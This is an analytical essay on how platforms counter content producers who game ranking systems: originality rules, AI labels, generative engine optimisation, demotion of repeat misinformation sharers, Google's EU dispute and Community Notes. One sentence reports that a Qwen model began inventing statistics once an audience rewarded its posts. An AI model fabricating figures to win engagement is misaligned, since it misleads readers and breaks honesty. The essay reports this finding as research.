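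YouTube made a similar change to Shorts in October 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content*, quotes the company as saying it would reduce the reach of videos that people re-upload "without adding anything of your own". Commentary, educational value or unusual editing can count as an addition. Channels that mainly repost other people's videos will probably get less distribution. Bonk (2026), in *YouTube takes aim at clipper accounts, will prioritize original Shorts*, asked whether this would hurt creators who cut clips from their own long videos. It shouldn't, as long as YouTube can tell that the clip channel and the main channel belong to the same person, because its wording refers only to content from "other creators".

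These rules protect people whose work others steal, but they do little against AI content farms. A newly generated video of a cat losing his partner isn't a copy, even if a thousand other videos have the same plot. By making copying less profitable, the rules may encourage some aggregators to generate videos instead. To limit these videos, platforms would need to judge whether each one adds anything new, which is much harder than finding duplicates.

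### Labels

Labels let a platform leave AI content up and tell users what it is. In the European Union, most of the AI Act's duties to mark AI content have applied since 2 August 2026, with a grace period for AI systems already on the market. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested labelling on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by uploading images and videos from ten popular AI tools, with the standard hidden signals that identify AI content left intact. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads.

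The platforms did worse with posts that other people had uploaded. Among posts on subjects such as elections and health, the researchers identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic content that could pass as authentic, and only 14 (33%) had a label. The sample is small and came from keyword searches, so it doesn't give a rate for the platforms as a whole.

Producers have a reason to avoid AI labels, since other studies have found that engagement can fall when a post carries one. But on LinkedIn, AI-written posts did better than their authors' other posts. An author who wants engagement would therefore do best to use AI without disclosing it.

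*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models this choice. Creators decide whether to use AI and whether to admit it, and the platform catches only some of those who hide it. Requiring disclosure benefits the platform only when AI content is fairly good and saves a moderate amount of money. If AI content is poor, the rule mainly discourages creators from using AI. If it is very good, the rule puts viewers off content they would have valued. Creators as a group lose from disclosure even when the platform gains. But the model assumes that better content gets more engagement, so it doesn't cover content that gets engagement by being bad.

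### Writing for AI answers

A growing number of people put their questions to systems such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, which write an answer and cite a few sources. Users don't see a ranked list of results, so a publisher needs the system to use and cite its page, preferably early in the answer and at length. Some publishers have begun to rewrite pages for this purpose, a practice called generative engine optimisation.

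In *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024), Aggarwal and colleagues ran an early test of whether rewriting a web page could make it more visible in AI-generated answers. They took the top five Google results for each question, rewrote pages in nine ways and had a language model answer from the results. They measured visibility as a source's share of the answer, with earlier citations counting for more. Adding quotations, statistics or references increased a page's visibility by up to about 40%. Keyword stuffing, which had worked on search engines in the 1990s, did little or nothing.

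The test measured visibility, not accuracy. References and figures can also help readers, but inventing a statistic takes less work than finding a real one. El and Zou's Qwen model began making up numbers once an audience rewarded its posts. The gains also shrink or reverse when everyone uses the same tactic. When Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages at once, adding references more than doubled the visibility of the fifth result and cut that of the first by about 30%. Their main tests used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so current systems may respond differently.

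*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, from July 2026, models what happens when publishers keep adjusting. Each page is a point in a space where nearby points have similar content. A publisher's payoff is:

$$u_i = r_i - \lambda_i d_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the publisher's share of the citations, $d_i$ is how far its page has moved from what it originally wanted to write, and $\lambda_i$ is how strongly it prefers not to move. The pages closest to the answer get the most citations. The answer, unlike a search query, changes when publishers change their pages, because the system writes it partly from those pages.

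The outcome depends on how the system divides citations. If the closest page gets them all, a publisher can win everything by moving slightly closer than its rival, who then has a reason to move again. In simulations with five publishers, the publishers almost never settled under this rule. They usually settled when closer pages got more citations but the others still got some. The paper proves that they must settle under one such rule, in which a page's share falls linearly with its distance, but only if the system draws on every publisher's page. Real systems select a few pages first, so the proof doesn't cover them.

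A stable outcome wasn't necessarily better for users. The winner-takes-all rule generally produced more relevant answers and citations than the stable rules, although publishers had to distort their pages more. Answers became less relevant as the system relied more on publishers' pages and less on its own knowledge. The paper attributes this decline to competition among publishers, but part of it would occur without competition. The simulations place the system's own knowledge close to the question and scatter the original pages at random, so relying on the pages makes answers less relevant even if publishers change nothing. A run in which publishers kept their original pages would separate the two effects.

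## What has been measured about demotion, 2018 to 2026

A platform that catches a producer gaming its ranking can respond without removing anything. It can demote the post, demote everything from the same source, stop paying the producer, or change the ranking proxy so that the trick no longer works. These responses differ in what the producer loses.

| Response | What the producer loses | Whom it hardly affects |
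|---|---|---|
| Demoting a post | That post's reach | Producers with many cheap posts |
| Demoting the source | The reach of everything it posts | Producers who can easily open a new account |
| Withholding payment | Income from the platform | Political parties, and sites that earn money elsewhere |
| Changing the proxy | The advantage of the old trick | Producers who quickly learn a new one |

Suppose a page publishes 100 posts a month, and each gets 10,000 views with a plain headline. A teasing headline doubles the views, but the platform recognises 30% of teasing headlines and cuts those posts to 4,000 views. The average teasing post then gets:

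$$0.7\times 20{,}000+0.3\times 4{,}000=15{,}200 \text{ views}$$

Even after demotion, a post with a teasing headline gets 52% more views than an honest one, so demoting single posts doesn't stop the page from using the trick. If the page uses ten teasing headlines a month, it gains 52,000 views. But if the platform also cuts the whole page's reach by 40%, the page gets about 631,000 views a month instead of a million. Withholding payment would not reduce its views, which are enough for a political party that wants votes.

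Demotion and demonetisation both depend on the platform recognising the trick, and often it can recognise only a surface pattern, such as a clickbait phrase. Filtering those phrases does not reduce the reward for clicks, so writers still have an incentive to reword their headlines. When YouTube replaced clicks with watch time, rewording a title no longer helped a video that people left after four seconds, but some creators padded their videos instead. A new metric is therefore an improvement only if the tricks it rewards do less harm than those the old one rewarded. Padding a video wastes a few minutes of viewers' time, whereas Facebook's 2018 formula gave political parties an incentive to attack one another.

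Rules against patterns can still help by making gaming harder, but Immorlica and colleagues show that this can also lower the quality of what people see.

### Zuckerberg's argument about borderline content

Zuckerberg made the best-known case for demotion in a note dated 15 November 2018 (copy in the correspondence of the Dutch Ministry of Health, 2020). He wrote that the closer content comes to what Facebook bans, the more people engage with it on average, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Facebook's researchers had found this pattern with revealing photos and with offensive posts that didn't meet its definition of hate speech. He argued that banning more content wouldn't solve the problem, because the same pattern would appear just inside the new line. He proposed reducing a post's reach more the closer it came to the line, so that producers would have no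 reason to approach it.

The argument is plausible. If people respond more to more provocative posts, the most engaging post that Facebook permits will always be the one closest to being banned. But Zuckerberg gave no figures, and nobody outside the company seems to have tested the pattern across Facebook.

The remedy depends on how steeply the penalty rises. As an invented example, let $x$ run from 0 for a harmless post to 1 for a post right at the line. A post would get $10{,}000(1+2x)$ views without a penalty, and the platform multiplies this by $1-0.8x$:

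$$V(x)=10{,}000(1+2x)(1-0.8x)$$

| Closeness to the line ($x$) | Views without the penalty | Views with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.375 | 17,500 | 12,250 |
| 1 | 30,000 | 6,000 |

A post at the line between allowed and prohibited content loses 80% of its views to demotion. A post three-eighths of the way from harmless to that line loses only 30%, and its producer still gets 22.5% more views than from a harmless post. To remove that gain, the platform would have to cut the second post's views by at least 43%.

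Producers who know this curve will aim for 0.375, which is worse than 0 but much better than the 1 they would choose without a penalty. If the curve is steep enough throughout, the platform should want them to know it, since a penalty deters only people who expect it. Revealing how the classifier estimates $x$ is riskier, because a writer who learns that it relies on certain insulting words can make the same insult without them.

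Demotion is also harder to automate than a ban, because the classifier has to estimate how close a post comes to breaking a rule as well as whether it breaks it. Of the content Facebook removed in 2018, its systems found 96% of the nudity before anyone reported it, but only 52% of the hate speech. Both figures exclude content that Facebook never found. Zuckerberg said the company was focusing most on clickbait and misinformation, but Facebook generally demoted clickbait instead of banning it, so there was no rule for a headline to come close to breaking.

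He also planned to let people turn the reduction off. If those who enjoy provocative posts did so, the producers of those posts would keep their best audience. By favouring comments, Facebook's 2018 ranking formula also rewarded much of the provocation that the penalty was meant to discourage.

### Facebook's repeat offenders

The best independent evidence on demotion concerns misinformation. Facebook demoted posts that its fact-checking partners had rated false, as well as pages, groups and websites that repeatedly shared such posts. In 2021, it extended the penalty to all posts by individual users who did the same (*Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation*). A Facebook employee had told a journalist that two strikes within 90 days made an account a repeat offender.

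Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022), in *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites*, tested whether demotion reduced engagement. Facebook didn't publish a list of demoted groups, so they searched for administrators who had posted Facebook's notice that it had reduced their group's distribution. This turned up 86 groups, nearly all from late February 2021 onwards. They also looked for groups that had repeatedly shared links rated false by Science Feedback, one of Facebook's fact-checking partners. For websites, they compared engagement during periods when a site had at least two recent false articles with engagement the rest of the time.

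| Sample | Comparison | Median change in engagement per post or article |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that posted Facebook's notice | 30 days after the notice and 30 days before | −16% |
| 138 groups that repeatedly shared false links | Repeat-offender periods and other periods | −31% |
| 275 websites with widely shared false articles | Repeat-offender periods and other periods | −41% |
| 168 further websites, with smaller audiences | Repeat-offender periods and other periods | −47% |

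These are changes in likes, comments and shares, because the researchers had no access to views. Demotion is the most likely explanation for the fall. Engagement can also fall for other reasons, such as the end of a news story, but an earlier study by Théro and Vincent found no such fall among groups in 2019 and 2020, before Facebook applied the rule to groups. The true effect may be larger than the table shows, since the researchers had only some of the fact-checks that Facebook used and must have misdated some of the penalties.

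The producers hardly changed their behavior. Among 81 groups that had posted the notice, the median number of posts fell from 14.4 a day to 11.9, a drop that could be due to chance. The median share of links to low-credibility websites was 10% both before and after. Posting about 17 times a day would have made up for a 16% loss of engagement per post, but the typical group didn't do that.

Groups are a weak test of how producers respond, though, because ordinary members write many of the posts and the notice goes to administrators. A website with staff and advertising income has more reason to adapt. According to Rappler, Vincent, who directs Science Feedback, told a fact-checking conference that some people who had shared false stories by accident corrected them, but that those who did it on a massive scale had "no intention of changing their behavior in any way". As a fact-checker he isn't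 a neutral observer, but he was describing a limit of his own programme.

The penalty also seems to have done little to reduce engagement with the offenders over time. Total daily engagement with the groups showed no trend during 2021. Engagement with the websites fell from mid-2020, but it fell in the same way on Twitter, which had no fact-checking partnership. There was no comparison group, however, so it's possible that the groups would have grown without the penalty.

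Producers could easily avoid the penalty. A group's administrator could cancel a strike by deleting the false post, and the owner of a page or website could cancel one by adding a correction. Both are worth encouraging, but a producer could wait until a post had collected most of its views and then delete it. Because strikes expired after 90 days, a site could also publish a false story every 91 days, about four a year, and never have two strikes at once. Vincent and colleagues proposed counting a cancelled strike as half a strike and doubling the expiry period to 180 days.

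In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users (Hendrix, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg announces major changes to Meta's content moderation policies and operations*). Facebook's penalty for repeat offenders relied on fact-checkers' ratings, so the platform could no longer issue these strikes there.

### Clickbait rules, on the platforms' word

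Facebook's rules on clickbait and engagement bait don't seem to have had a comparable outside evaluation. Meta's *Inauthentic sharing* describes a related rule that reduces the reach of people and pages that artificially boost their views or engagement, but outsiders can't tell which accounts the company has demoted under it. The evidence for Google's 45% reduction in low-quality search results, and for the fall in rage bait that X's former head of product described, also comes only from the companies.

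The study of misinformation was possible because fact-checkers publish their verdicts, but nobody keeps a similar public list of clickbait. A researcher could count how often publishers use phrases such as "what happens next", but a fall wouldn't show whether they had stopped teasing readers or had reworded their headlines. It would be better to take random samples of headlines from before and after a rule, remove the dates, and ask people which ones withhold or exaggerate something. Comparing these with headlines the same publishers used elsewhere would show whether any change was specific to Facebook.

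### Mistakes and appeals

In a 2018 note, Zuckerberg admitted that Facebook's reviewers were wrong more than 10% of the time for some kinds of content. They reviewed over two million items a day, so a 10% error rate for all content would have meant over 200,000 mistakes daily. In January 2025, he cited "too many mistakes" as a reason for changing Meta's policy.

Errors matter more when a platform demotes whole sources. An honest page that posts 14 times a day makes 1,260 posts in 90 days. If a program wrongly flags 1% of honest posts, the page will collect about 13 false strikes, and two are enough for a penalty. Even with one error in 10,000, about 0.7% of such pages would get two strikes or more. Facebook's misinformation rule largely avoided this because fact-checkers reviewed only a small selection of posts. A rule that a program enforces on every post would work better if it used the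 proportion of bad posts, so that it doesn't penalise people for posting a lot.

A producer may not know about a demotion, since a fall in views has many possible causes. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023), Meta promised more detailed notices about strikes and penalties. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, expected these notices to help users understand why Meta had restricted them. Notices also help dishonest producers. A content farm that posts ten versions of the same trick can see which ones Facebook caught and keep using the others.

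Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations*, reported on 29 October that YouTube is testing a way for channels facing termination for spam, usually after three strikes in 90 days, to repair their violations. The test doesn't cover demotion. YouTube locks an eligible channel for 30 days, during which the owner can't upload but can edit or delete videos, or appeal. If the remaining videos pass a review, YouTube unlocks the channel. An owner whose repairs fail can still save the channel by deleting every video within the 30 days.

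For somebody who has spent years building a channel, this is much better than losing it because of a misunderstanding. A farm can also use it to delete old videos, which may have earned most of what they ever will, and keep its subscribers. The lock still prevents it from uploading for a month. The trial is at an early stage, and YouTube has not yet released any results.

Moderation can affect some producers more than others even when the platform makes no mistakes. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) models a platform with a political majority and minority, where people react badly to posts from the other side even when the posts are polite. Suppose 70% of users belong to the majority, and one in ten readers likes a post from their own side or sends a hostile reply to one from the other side. For every 100 readers, a polite post from the minority gets three likes and seven hostile replies.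 If the platform removes toxic posts and the polite post then reaches 200 people, it gets six likes and 14 hostile replies, and its author may prefer to stop posting. A majority author who reaches 200 people gets 14 likes and six hostile replies, and may post more.

The rule in this example is neutral and accurate, but it drives away people who never broke it. Demoting toxic posts should have a similar effect, because it also leaves more room for the remaining posts. But this result is theoretical and holds only when the audience is lopsided and the sides are strongly hostile to each other.

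### Google and the European Commission

The largest dispute about demotion concerns pages that rank higher because of the reputation of the site hosting them. For example, a newspaper might let a commercial partner run a coupon section on its website, where the coupons rank higher than they would on a site of their own. Google introduced a policy against exploiting this in March 2024 and widened it that November. Its staff could demote such a section by hand. *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warned that moving a penalised section elsewhere on the same site wouldn't resolve the problem and might bring broader penalties.

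Publishers objected that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are an ordinary source of income, and that a demotion could remove this content from search almost overnight (Stanciuc, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, 2026). The German media company ActMeraki complained in April 2025, The Current reported. On 13 November the European Commission announced an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, after finding "indications" that Google was demoting news sites that carried other companies' promotional content (Euronews, *Brussels to probe Google for allegedly demoting news in search results*, 2025). Google called the investigation misguided. A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

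Google offered changes in May 2026 (The Star, *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine*, 2026) and announced a new approach in August. Since 30 August, a manual penalty under the site reputation policy has had no effect on searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the affected section from the rest of the site so that, over time, it ranks independently, according to the company's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). The demotions continue outside the area. Site owners still get a notice and can ask Google to reconsider, and eligible owners can then take the dispute to mediation.

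Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, compares separation to withdrawing a subsidy. Google stops counting the host site's reputation when it ranks the separated section. Suppose a newspaper's coupon section earns 30 points for its own pages and another 40 from the newspaper's reputation. A demotion might cut its score from 70 to 10, while separation would leave it with 30. A useful section that Google has misjudged therefore keeps whatever rank it can earn by itself, and a poor one loses the advantage that made it worth hosting. Separation looks like the better remedy in both cases, but Google hasn't said how long it takes, and a section could keep getting traffic from its host's reputation in the meantime.

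Meijer (2026), in *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*, reports that a Commission spokesman welcomed what he called the "repeal" of the policy and said the Commission would monitor how Google applied the new one. Google says it remains committed to the policy. The Commission had aimed to finish within 12 months, by November 2026, but there seems to be no public report that it has closed the case.

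The change could also provide the kind of evidence that most demotion rules lack. Austria is in the European Economic Area and Switzerland isn't, so a researcher could compare how much partner content German-language newspapers in the two countries publish over the next year. If the Austrian papers added much more than the Swiss ones, that would suggest demotion had been deterring it. Some of their readers search from the other country, which would make the difference a little less clear.

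### Surveys and approval across opposed groups

A platform can also look for signals that are harder to fake, such as survey responses, since producers can't choose who answers. Facebook and YouTube both use surveys.

Suppose a million people watch a video, and YouTube gets an answer from one in 1,000, with an average of three stars. To raise the average to 3.1, a producer would need about 53 extra five-star answers:

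$$\frac{1{,}000\times 3+53\times 5}{1{,}053}\approx 3.1$$

If one in 1,000 viewers answers, a producer would need about 53,000 fake viewers to get 53 extra answers, but only 53 fake accounts to get 53 extra likes.

Creators can still game the program that predicts everyone else's answers. If viewers tend to give five stars to videos with gentle music and a grateful host, the program may raise its predictions for any video that has both. Creators don't see these predictions, but they can see which of their videos YouTube recommends and copy what those have in common. They can also ask loyal viewers to answer any survey with five stars. YouTube checks the predictions against real survey answers, which should expose a trick that fools only the program if the sample includes enough of the affected videos.

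Survey answers can be an imperfect measure of value even when nobody games them. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the new feed was less angry than Twitter's but also showed users fewer tweets from the other political side.

A different safeguard is to require approval from people who usually disagree. X does this in Community Notes, where users rate the notes that others propose to add to posts. In its basic form, the method that X has published predicts the rating $r$ that user $u$ gives note $n$ as:

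$$r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_uf_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $i_u$ adjusts for how generous or strict each rater is. The program uses past ratings to estimate where each user and each note fall on a scale of opinion, $f_u$ and $f_n$. The term $i_n$ measures the approval that this scale can't explain, and X shows notes whose $i_n$ is high enough.

For example, 300 users from one side and 100 from the other rate two notes. The partisan note is approved by 90% of the larger side and 10% of the smaller, and the fair note by 70% of each. Both get 280 votes out of 400, so a simple count can't separate them. If the two sides are at +1 and −1 and the other terms are zero, the partisan note has $i_n=0.5$ and $f_n=0.4$, while the fair one has $i_n=0.7$ and $f_n=0$. Recruiting more supporters from the larger side would win the simple count for the partisan note but wouldn't raise its $i_n$.

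To get around this, a group needs accounts that appear to belong to the other side. The accounts could rate old notes as the other side would, wait for the program to place them on that side, and then support the group's own note. This takes more work than buying likes, but AI agents can do much of it.

The same method could improve the reports that platforms use to find bad posts. Bao and Liu warn that a dominant group may report posts as toxic just because it disagrees with them. A platform could ignore toxicity reports unless people from both sides made them.

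There is little evidence from deployment about how producers respond. Since October 2023, X has paid creators nothing for posts that Community Notes has corrected, but it has not shown that creators became more accurate. Choosing which notes to display is also a much narrower task than ranking a feed. If reach depended on approval from both sides, producers would have a reason to make whatever neither side minds. That could mean careful explanations of tax law, but it could also mean cat videos, which would cost less to make. Attacks on a small group that both sides dislike would also do well.
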